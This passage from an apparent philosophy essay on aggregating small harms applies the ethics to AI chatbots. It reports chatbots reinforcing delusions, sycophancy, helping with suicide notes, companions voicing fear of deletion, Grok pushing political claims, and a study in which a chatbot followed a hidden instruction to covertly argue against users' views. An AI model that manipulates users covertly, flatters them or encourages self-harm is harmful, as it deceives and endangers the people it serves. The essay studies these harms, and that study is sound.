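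Before starting, the engineers discover another fault, which would kill one person. Mild impairment isn't relevant to death, so the 100 claims of mild impairment no longer count. Severe impairment is relevant to death, and ten cases of it outweigh one death, so the team should now repair the fault that would severely impair ten people. Discovering the lethal fault has reversed the choice between the other two, even though nobody is going to repair it.

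A customer who chose soup over salad, then switched to salad on hearing that there was also fish, would seem confused. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that the regulator's options have changed in a morally important way. They argue that sparing people a mild impairment is good, but that leaving someone to die in order to do it would disrespect that person, while leaving them to die to spare ten people a severe impairment would not. Tomlin accepts this reply and adds that utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, can also face choices that go round in a circle, for example if one candidate for a prize would be especially miserable about losing to a particular rival.

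Compared two at a time, the regulator's choices do form a cycle. The regulator would prevent the ten severe cases rather than the death, the 100 mild cases rather than the ten severe ones, and the death rather than the 100 mild ones. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that this causes problems that Voorhoeve has not solved.

It also gives power to whoever draws up the list of options. A company that did not want to repair the fault affecting 100 people could draw attention to a lethal fault that nobody intended to repair. A regulator who uses the relevance rule should therefore consider all of its feasible options, and only those, from the start.

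### When serious and slight harms are mixed together

Tomlin raises what he considers a worse problem for the relevance rule, which compares each claim with a stronger one. When the harms within a group are mixed, it is unclear which stronger claim to use. In most examples, everyone in a group faces the same harm, but an AI product might kill one user, injure ten and annoy a million.

One possibility is to judge whether a claim is relevant by comparing it with the strongest claim anywhere in the situation. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. On this view, they should save the 100. If they learn on the way that a dying person is also with the 100, they should turn round and save the ten, because the claim to life makes the 100 mild claims irrelevant and the ten severe claims outweigh one death. The view therefore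 implies that adding a dying person to a group can make the group less worth saving.

The other possibility is to compare each claim only with the strongest opposing claim. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion such people join the other. The single mild claim counts because the strongest claim against it is severe impairment, but the billion mild claims don't because the strongest claim against them is a death. The one extra person could therefore change the decision in favour of the dying person, even though a billion people with the same impairment are on the other side. Tomlin tries more complicated rules, but they have similar results, and he says these arguments led him to abandon the relevance view. Mann defends and extends it in *The relevance view*.

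In another version, a claim can be irrelevant to one question and relevant to the next. Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, calls this local relevance and calls the alternative global relevance. On a local view, the rescuer first asks whether one side has enough serious claims to match the deaths on the other. If it does, she sets those claims aside and considers the lesser ones. Tomlin objects that hundreds of thousands of lives could then depend on whether one person has a headache, which is what Kamm wanted to avoid.

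Tomlin also objects that the rule doesn't fit most budget decisions. A hospital with $1 million, for example, could pay for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could help any two of these people, so under the second step of Voorhoeve's rule no two claims compete, and the rule gives no answer, even though the dying and the people with headaches seem to compete for the money. A regulator with a limited number of inspectors is in the same position.

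The rule is hard to extend to budgets. Suppose the hospital can save a dying patient very cheaply, and must then choose between a few expensive treatments for severe impairment and many cheap ones for mild impairment. If the dying patient's claim still sets the standard for which claims count, the hospital has to ignore the mild cases even though it has already saved that patient.

### Horton's dilemma

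Horton (2018) argues in *Always Aggregate* that no version of limited aggregation can avoid this kind of problem. Hart (2024) works through the argument with numbers in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Suppose four lost limbs matter exactly as much as one death, and lost fingers can be weighed against paraplegia but not against death. A doctor should then save five people's limbs rather than one person's life. In a separate choice, she should save 1,000 people's fingers rather than save 100 people from paraplegia.

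Suppose the two winning groups are on one ward, the two losing groups are on another, and the doctor can treat only one ward. If she treats the limbs and fingers, a problem appears when the patients arrive in a different order. At first, one ward holds a dying man and the other holds 1,000 people about to lose a finger, and she should save the man. Then 100 people facing paraplegia join his ward, and five people about to lose limbs join the other. His ward has gained more patients than the other, and their conditions are worse, yet she now abandons it. If she instead treats the dying man's ward, she saves two groups that would each have lost separately.

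Hart thinks the doctor should save the dying man's ward. Two losing groups winning together is no stranger than a football team winning when each of its players is worse than his opponent. The team can win because its players affect one another. Claims also affect one another, since a death can make a lost finger irrelevant. Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The lost limbs then match the paraplegia, which leaves nothing to match the death, and the fingers do not count.

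Horton objects to the view that combining the choices can reverse the answer. Horton imagines that the doctor makes each choice by pressing a button, but her arms are slightly too short to press both at once. It would be ridiculous, Horton argues, if the length of her arms changed whom she should save. Hart agrees, but says that her reach is irrelevant. On Hart's view, the doctor should treat the choices as one if making one limits what she can do in the other, and as two if they are independent.

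Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, raises another challenge to limited aggregation, based on risk. It seems better to spare someone a migraine than to protect that person from a sufficiently tiny risk of death. But if a doctor makes this choice for enough people in turn, somebody will almost certainly die so that the others can avoid migraines, which limited aggregation was supposed to forbid. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk, and that the fault lies in Horton's assumptions about how choices made at different times should fit together.

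These objections show that limited aggregation needs a better rule for mixed groups and for series of decisions. They are less of a problem for its answer in the headache case, where every user faces the same slight harm and every patient faces death, because the headaches are irrelevant there under all the proposed ways of comparing claims.

### Many slight harms to one person

So far, each user has had only one headache. If one person has thousands of them, that person suffers the total, so Taurek's objection no longer applies. Tomlin notes that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death even if no single ailment is, and suggests applying the relevance rule to the whole policy rather than to each decision.

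Suppose an AI system that people have to use at work gives the same million employees an hour's headache every working day for 20 years. At 250 working days a year, each of them spends 5,000 hours in pain, the equivalent of nearly seven months of continuous pain. That could well be serious enough to weigh against the patients' deaths. A regulator who asked each morning whether that day's headaches justified stopping the system would always say no, and would miss the most important harm, which is the total pain each employee suffers over the 20 years.

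Some philosophers resist adding up slight harms even within one life. Larry Temkin has argued that mild discomfort throughout a life, however long, would be preferable to two years of excruciating torture. Norcross disagrees. Suppose a 1,000-year life that was blissful except for two years of torture would be exactly as good as a 100-year life that was blissful except for a constant painful hangnail. The person living each life is then offered either an extra 10,000 years of bliss or a longer, equally good period with a hangnail. If the person with the torture chooses the bliss and the other chooses the hangnail, their lives can be equally long and equally good, differing only in that one contains two years of torture and the other 11,000 years of hangnail pain, yet Temkin's claim implies that the life with the torture is worse.

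Repeated harms can also be too small to notice. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that delivers an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds too little current for him to feel and earns him $10,000, so he always has a reason to go one step further. By the end, he is in such pain that he would return all the money to get back to zero. Norcross argues that some steps must have made a real difference, because the man was not screaming at the start and is screaming at the end. A company that made its chatbot slightly harder to stop using every month might likewise seriously harm its users without them noticing any of the changes.

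### Many lesser wrongs by one government

In his 2014 article, McMahan describes another kind of sum, made up of different wrongs by one government. The government restricts religious liberty, censors political dissent and other information, and bans strikes and protest rallies. It forces some people into jobs they did not choose, rigs elections so that it will almost certainly stay in power, and gives dissenters short prison sentences. When citizens act together to change any of this, a large security force makes mass arrests. Together, these wrongs affect most people in the country.

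Suppose that none of these wrongs is bad enough on its own to make the members of the government liable to be killed. Each member is still partly responsible for every wrong, and so is liable to some harm as a means of ending it. McMahan argues that with enough wrongs, those harms could add up to a harm as bad as death. Each member could then be liable to be killed if that were necessary to end all the wrongs together. Members of the security force who used violence to protect the government would probably be liable to attack too. Ending censorship or freeing the churches could therefore be part of a just cause for a revolution or a humanitarian intervention, even though neither would be a just cause alone.

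McMahan adds up the harm that each wrongdoer is liable to suffer, which is different from adding up headaches. He doesn't have to claim that the victims' losses combine into one enormous loss, so even someone who agreed with Taurek about headaches could accept his conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to some companies. Suppose an AI company's managers secretly sell users' private messages, keep charging people who have cancelled, hide evidence that the product keeps children awake, and sack employees who complain. Perhaps none of these wrongs alone would justify closing the company, but together they might. Losing a business is a much smaller harm than death, so the wrongs would not need to be as serious as those of McMahan's government.

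However, the case is about wrongs, and a harm is not always a wrong. McMahan notes that a person's liability can depend on whether the victim accepted the risk. If the company clearly warned users about headaches and they chose to use the system anyway, it may not have wronged any of them, even if there were a billion users.

Responsibility is also more divided in a company than in McMahan's government, whose members all share responsibility for every wrong. An engineer who designed the payment page may have known nothing about the sale of messages, so the chief executive could be liable to lose far more than most of the staff.

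It is also doubtful that trivial wrongs add up without limit. If the company wrongly caused a billion headaches, and each one made the chief executive liable to a tiny bit more harm, the total harm he was liable to could easily exceed the harm of death. But killing him to prevent the headaches seems as disproportionate as killing someone to stop him from tickling a million people. The wrongs in McMahan's example are all fairly serious attacks on people's freedom, so the example does not show that the most trivial wrongs would add up in the same way.

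The company's wrongs also don't make the 100 patients liable to be harmed, so the government still has to decide whether the headaches can be weighed against the patients' deaths.

### A tiny risk of death for everyone

The government may not know who the 100 patients are. If all billion users are equally likely to need the hospital equipment, stopping the system will expose each of them to a one-in-ten-million chance of death and spare each of them a headache. Many people would accept that risk to avoid a headache, as they do when they cross a busy road to buy aspirin.

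Whether small harms to many people can justify stopping an AI system depends on when we judge the decision. We can judge it ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what people actually end up suffering. Ex ante, every user might reasonably prefer the government to stop the system, but ex post, 100 people will have died so that the others could avoid a headache.

The philosopher Johann Frick defends ex ante judgement in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Contractualism, which Scanlon also defends, holds that we must be able to justify our actions to each affected person individually. In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be produced in time. One would save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The other would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of escaping unharmed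 and a one-in-1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors choose the riskier vaccine, but Frick thinks they should choose it because it gives every child better prospects.

He gives a different answer if doctors already know which 1,000 children the better vaccine will fail to protect. Those children would face certain death so that others could avoid a limp, and nobody could justify that to them. By the same reasoning, the government should not stop the AI system if the 100 patients are already in hospital and depend on it. It also should not stop the system if the 100 will come from a group of 10,000 people who are already seriously ill, because each of them would face a 1% chance of death.

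Critics object that the moral difference between known and unknown victims is much smaller than Frick thinks. Norcross's examples from 1997 support them. In one, almost everyone in New York has died in an accident, and the governor decides to kill the few survivors. It makes no moral difference whether he has officials write down their names first or drops a hydrogen bomb without finding out who they are. If Frick were right, a company could sometimes make a dangerous decision easier to justify by avoiding tests that would show which users it would kill.

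Ex ante judgement can also seem to permit doing terrible things to people chosen by lottery. Suppose a government picks one citizen at random for fatal medical experiments that will save many others. Before the draw, the plan improves everyone's chance of survival. Frick replies that a plan with several stages must be justifiable to each person at every stage. After the draw, the government cannot justify the experiment to the person it has picked.

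Another difficulty with ex ante judgement is that each person's prospects do not show whether people would die separately or all together. It therefore treats a small risk of human extinction like an equal risk to each person of dying in a separate accident, although many people would consider extinction far worse.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses small risks to defend full aggregation. He thinks most people would agree that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would be expected to die. Most would also agree that it is better for five million people each to face that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million such headaches.

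A supporter of limited aggregation can reject the first of these claims. Tomlin reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to argue against adding up many people's small risks of death when someone else faces certain serious harm. But a regulator who never added up small risks could let a company expose a billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about 1,000 of them. When the risks are independent and the number of deaths is this predictable, it seems more sensible to treat the risks as deaths, even though nobody knows who will die.

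### Huemer's torture dials

Governments make many decisions, and people who lose from one may gain from another. In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) shows that judging such decisions one at a time can give a different answer from judging them together. He challenges the view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they bring someone else a somewhat greater benefit of the same kind.

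In his example, Mary works in a prison where two prisoners are being unjustly tortured with electric current. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. One increases prisoner A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much. The other does the reverse. If both prisoners start at a pain level of 3, the results are as follows.

| What Mary has done | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
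| Turned only the dial that hurts A | 4 | 1 |
| Turned both dials | 2 | 2 |

Turning one dial tortures A more in order to help B, and then turning the other tortures B more in order to help A. The view forbids each act. Yet both prisoners are better off after Mary has turned both dials, and if a single dial had produced that result, she should clearly have turned it.

Huemer relies on the principle that whether behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one action or two. He also relies on the principle that if one action is wrong, and a second is still wrong once you have done the first, then it is wrong to do both. He concludes that we should take consequentialism seriously, because it allows Mary to turn either dial or both.

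An obvious reply is that the prisoners would consent to the pair of changes, but each might agree only to the change that helps him, since neither deserves any pain. Another reply is that turning each dial is permissible because the two turns together help both prisoners. Huemer answers with a case in which Mary turns one dial and leaves her job. Ten years later, in a different prison, she finds the same two men attached to the same kind of machine and turns the other dial. Opponents of consequentialism would normally condemn both acts, and Huemer sees no reason why shortening the delay to one second should change that.

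McMahan's article contains a better reply for cases in which Mary plans both turns from the start. He thinks an act that harms someone can be justified if it also prevents a greater harm to the same person, and that the prevented harm needn't be much greater, as a lesser-evil justification would require. Together, the two turns meet this condition for both prisoners. It is less clear how to justify the first turn if Mary might be called away before the second, so she should be confident that she can finish.

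The same problem could arise for a regulator. Suppose one order slightly harms deaf users of an AI system and helps blind users twice as much, while another order does the reverse. Each order on its own makes some disabled people worse off to benefit others, but the two together help both groups, so it would be foolish to reject both orders.

But the headaches and deaths are different, because stopping the system leaves the 100 patients dead, and no later order can compensate them. Judging decisions together would help only before anyone knew who the patients would be, when a general policy of accepting tiny risks might improve everyone's prospects. Someone who judges the policy ex post will still object on behalf of the people it kills.

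### Whether enough of the wrong type of harm can ever qualify

Whether a type restriction can survive a billion headaches depends on the view of aggregation.

| View | Should the government stop the system? | Can enough headaches outweigh a death? |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes, unless the headaches are extremely mild | Yes |
| No aggregation | No | No |
| Limited aggregation | No | No, though they can outweigh lesser harms |
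| Ex ante contractualism | Only if the risk of death is spread widely enough | Only as a risk that everyone has reason to accept |

A full aggregationist has to treat any restriction on the type of harm that counts as a rule of thumb, because a large enough number of harms will always override it. Someone who refuses to add harms together can keep the restriction, but must also apply it to a billion cases of paralysis. Limited aggregation is the most plausible of these views, despite its unsolved problems, because it keeps the restriction where it is most convincing. It also makes the restriction depend on what people would lose through the action. A billion headaches cannot justify 100 deaths, but they could easily justify withdrawing a video game whose players would lose only some entertainment. A legislature may therefore have good reason to count small harms spread across many people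 even when a general would not.

Slight harms that are repeated or wrongful can give rise to reasons that don't depend on adding up trivial losses across strangers. Seven months of pain is a serious harm to the person who suffers it, and a government that commits enough lesser wrongs can make its members liable to force.

Slight harms on this scale are also unlikely, in practice, to be slight for everyone. If just one headache in ten million made a driver crash and die, a billion headaches would kill 100 people, as many as would die if the government stopped the system. Those deaths are the right type of harm on every view. A regulator should therefore find out what happens to the worst-affected users before deciding whether headaches can outweigh lives.

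## What is known about harms across AI users

In the example of the faulty display, we know how many users will get headaches and how many patients will die. People deciding about a real AI product have much less information. The product may contribute to the death or breakdown of a few users, or leave a very large number slightly worse off. It may also damage something people share, such as a fair election, without any individual being able to say what they have lost. Chatbots are useful for studying all of these harms because hundreds of millions of people use them, some while in crisis.

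### From a small percentage to a number of people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the total number of weekly users at more than 800 million. The numbers below apply OpenAI's estimates to that total.

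| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report. If a billion people used it every week and the shares stayed the same, 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might change considerably as its methods and users changed.

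Because the signs are so rare, a small error in detecting them makes a large difference. If 800,000 weekly users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 90% of them would flag 720,000 people. If it also wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, that would add about 480,000, for a total of 1.2 million, the same as in the table. Two in five flags would be false alarms, and the detector would still miss 80,000 people in danger. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

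Even a perfect count of users showing signs of suicidal planning would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because people who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot, just as people who are already ill turn to a doctor. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) defines harm by comparing a user's life with what it would have been without the AI system, or with a more responsibly designed one. OpenAI's percentages don't measure either difference. The share of users showing signs of suicidal planning could be 0.15% whether ChatGPT talked 200 people out of suicide every week and drove 20 to it, or talked 20 out of it and drove 200 to it.

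National statistics would probably not settle the matter either. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the rate by 1%, it would cause 720 more deaths, a very serious harm that would be hard to detect among so many. A fall of the same size would be equally hard to detect.

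### Deaths and lawsuits

Court cases give far more detail about individuals, but the plaintiffs' claims are so far only allegations. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot that played a fictional character. The next year, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued over their son's death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and assisted his suicidal behaviour. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman on behalf of teenagers and adults. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) lists wrongful death and assisted suicide among the claims. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

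In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

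OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August 2026, it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide, and all of the states' allegations may concern events before then. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports a similar failure.

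The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so a court could find that OpenAI misled people about safety without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how often chatbots do harm, because a person whose life a chatbot saved has no reason to sue and a bereaved family may never look at the chat history. But a transcript can be better evidence about one death than any percentage, because it contains the chatbot's replies in the days before the person died.

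### Whether safer designs work

OpenAI published its October 2025 figures to announce a redesigned model. More than 170 clinicians had helped the company train it to recognise distress, calm users down and direct them to professional help. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. In difficult conversations about other mental health problems, such as psychosis, the rate rose from 27% to 92%.

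OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to handle badly, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. However, OpenAI set the standards itself, and the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had also acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked because they underestimated how serious it was.

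Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published a larger independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours it looked for. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, but they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations.

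The newer models still sometimes failed when a request looked like an ordinary task. They would help with a story about suicide even when details suggested that the user was writing about himself, and a few helped write farewell notes. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, which may lack safeguards in the consumer apps. Because the users were simulated, the test shows that companies can make responses much safer, but not how many lives this saves.

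### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers can measure a slight harm more easily, because they can expose some people to it at random and compare them with everyone else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could quietly change people's opinions during ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used the service for four weeks so that they would become familiar with it and trust it.

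For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income. The researchers chose this policy because few Americans have firm views on it and conversations about work or money offer many openings to mention it.

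The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them roughly ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument might have had no effect on the vote.

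This is partly because most people rarely came across the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it, so the researchers added suggested topics and economic news to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had seen it, but the chatbot had raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

The argument also did little to persuade the people who received it. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to make the argument received it more than twice as often as people whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

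The covert group rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The company might shift users' views more by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or by having it argue more forcefully, although users would then be more likely to notice. In other ways, the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and most political issues divide people more sharply than basic income does.

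A change of opinion is not always a harm. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, and most of those people are probably better off. But users can object to attempts to steer them without telling them. Such an attempt wrongs a user even if it fails, though the wrong is slight when it involves only an occasional remark about basic income.

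### Damage to shared institutions

Influence that barely affects any single voter can still affect the whole country. If a referendum would otherwise split 49.5% to 50.5%, a company could reverse the result by persuading one voter in a hundred to switch from the majority side. No one could point to a personal loss greater than a slightly altered opinion or a vote on the losing side, but the whole country would live under a law that most voters would have rejected without the company's interference.

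Open persuasion may be more dangerous here. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But such experiments pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which they seldom do otherwise. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting during one week in September 2026.

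Crude attempts to make a chatbot push political views are easy to spot. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Auditors could look for subtler attempts by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political.

Knox and colleagues suggest another way that chatbots could change a society. People influence their friends, who influence other friends. If many people come to rely on AI companions, more of that influence will come from AI systems and less from other people. This hypothesis would be very hard to test, because researchers can't observe the same country without chatbots. Harm to institutions might be greater than harm to individual users, but there is much less evidence about it.

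### Dependence and companionship

Some users come to treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. Knox and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. They describe features of these companions that might harm people, such as the lack of a natural endpoint to the relationship. Some users of Replika, a companion app, have felt guilty about deleting their accounts, and some companions have described themselves as hurt or afraid at the prospect. Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

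*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

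Based on the study, safety researchers at OpenAI, which had collaborated on it, suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports that some users had been severely affected. The objections to the study were reasonable, but a reminder does so little harm that fairly weak evidence is enough to justify it.

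An average across all users can hide harm to a small group. If a chatbot made a million people slightly less lonely and 10,000 much lonelier, the average user might seem better off. A company should therefore report results for its heaviest users separately.

### The people chatbots help

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College had built to provide therapy. The trial recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among depressed participants, symptoms fell by 51% on average in those who used Therabot, much more than in those who waited.

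A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people who know they are receiving treatment often improve partly for that reason. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. The result is therefore good evidence that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can help people with depression, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use for many purposes.

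General-purpose chatbots also have more ordinary benefits. According to OpenAI's own figures, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or getting things done, and they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with an average this low, a small number of teenagers could be spending many hours a day talking to it.

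### Whether the harmed and the helped are the same people

People who are depressed, isolated or unable to get other help are among those who may benefit most from a chatbot's support and among those most at risk from it. One person can belong to both groups, for example if a chatbot keeps him company for months and then gives him terrible advice during a crisis. But none of the evidence described here covers enough people for long enough to show how much the two groups overlap.

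The overlap between the users a chatbot helps and those it harms affects what would justify restricting it. Suppose a chatbot prevents 300 suicides a year and causes 100, and nobody can predict which users it will harm. Each vulnerable user then has better prospects with the chatbot than without it, which is a reason to keep it available while engineers make it safer.

Suppose that all 100 victims are under 18 and all 300 people saved are adults. The benefit to adults doesn't make the chatbot good for teenagers, and an effective age limit would prevent the 100 deaths without losing any of the 300 lives saved. If teenagers instead accounted for 60 of the lives saved and 20 of the deaths, the same age limit would result in 40 more deaths overall. Anyone proposing an age limit therefore needs separate figures for teenagers on benefit and harm, which neither the lawsuits nor OpenAI's percentages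 provide.

### The company's share of the responsibility

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, argue that a company can be responsible for chatbot conversations that it neither wrote nor could predict. The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people linked to a rise in suicides among young men after it appeared in 1774. They think that talking to a chatbot is like engaging with a fictional character, because users can know that it isn't real and still have strong feelings about it.

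The argument starts from the modest principle that people are morally responsible for harm that results from what they make if a reasonably careful person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to reduce the risk. Goethe could not predict how each reader would react or change the copies he had already sold. The developer of an online video game has more control, because it can watch how people play and update the rules.

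After releasing a chatbot, an AI company can monitor individual conversations and change how the chatbot responds. Replika's developer, for example, reduced its chatbots' capacity for erotic role play after they had sexually harassed users. A company may not know which users will come to harm, but it can foresee that some will become too attached to the chatbot or be encouraged to hurt themselves.

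A chatbot's design adds to the company's responsibility. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and an ending, a companion chatbot is always available, remembers earlier conversations and may tell users that it missed them. Voinea and colleagues argue that companies choose such features to keep people engaged, even though the features make it harder for some users to tell fiction from reality. Children, teenagers and people who form insecure attachments are especially vulnerable.

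The comparison with fiction fits companion chatbots better than general assistants. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a lump is dangerous isn't playing make-believe, and someone in a psychotic episode may have stopped treating the chatbot as a character. But the principle about foreseeable harm doesn't depend on the comparison, and it also applies to bad medical advice.

A company might also object that this gives it a reason not to monitor its users, since it would then foresee fewer risks. Voinea and colleagues can answer that responsibility also covers risks that a careful company would anticipate without reading anyone's messages. A stronger objection is that monitoring has practical limits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing conversations it has to review. The team's workload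 may excuse OpenAI for missing a particular message, but not for assigning so few people to the work if it could have afforded more.

Voinea and colleagues conclude that a company must take reasonable steps, such as reminding users that the chatbot is fictional, protecting minors and people in crisis, and correcting recurring failures, but not that it must prevent every death. If a chatbot keeps causing grave harm after serious attempts to fix it, the company may have to restrict it or take it off the market, depending on how much risk remains, how much good the product does and whether there are safer alternatives.

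A company that is responsible for harm from its chatbot has a weaker objection to the cost of redesigning it, but is not liable to whatever penalty a government chooses. Users who depend on the chatbot and have done nothing wrong can still object to losing it as strongly as if the company were not responsible.

### Redesign, age limit or halt

Deaths count on every view of aggregation, so they give the strongest case for changing a chatbot. A safer design might refuse to help a novelist write a character's farewell note, which is a small loss compared with a life. Under limited aggregation, such losses would not count against a death however many novelists were affected, but under full aggregation they would, which can have strange results. If a daily reminder to take a break took five seconds from each of 800 million people, they would lose about 127 years in total every day. A full aggregationist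 might therefore reject the reminder even if it saved two people a day who would each live another 40 years, because that is only 80 years in total.

Deaths linked to chatbots do not support shutting them down if a shutdown would also cause deaths. The worst loss to any one person is death in either case, and anyone who counts lives instead would need to know whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent. Nobody has a good estimate of either number. Transluce's results also suggest that a milder action would remove much of the danger. An age limit, which is stricter than a redesign but milder than a shutdown, would be easiest to defend if the safeguards for teenagers kept failing, since teenagers could still learn from other sources while companies fixed the safeguards.

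Covert persuasion harms each user so slightly that only full aggregation could weigh it against the loss of medical or psychological help. But a company can remove a hidden political instruction without taking anything valuable from its users. The only competing claim is the company's wish to influence people secretly, so limited aggregation also supports banning covert persuasion, though not halting the development of chatbots.

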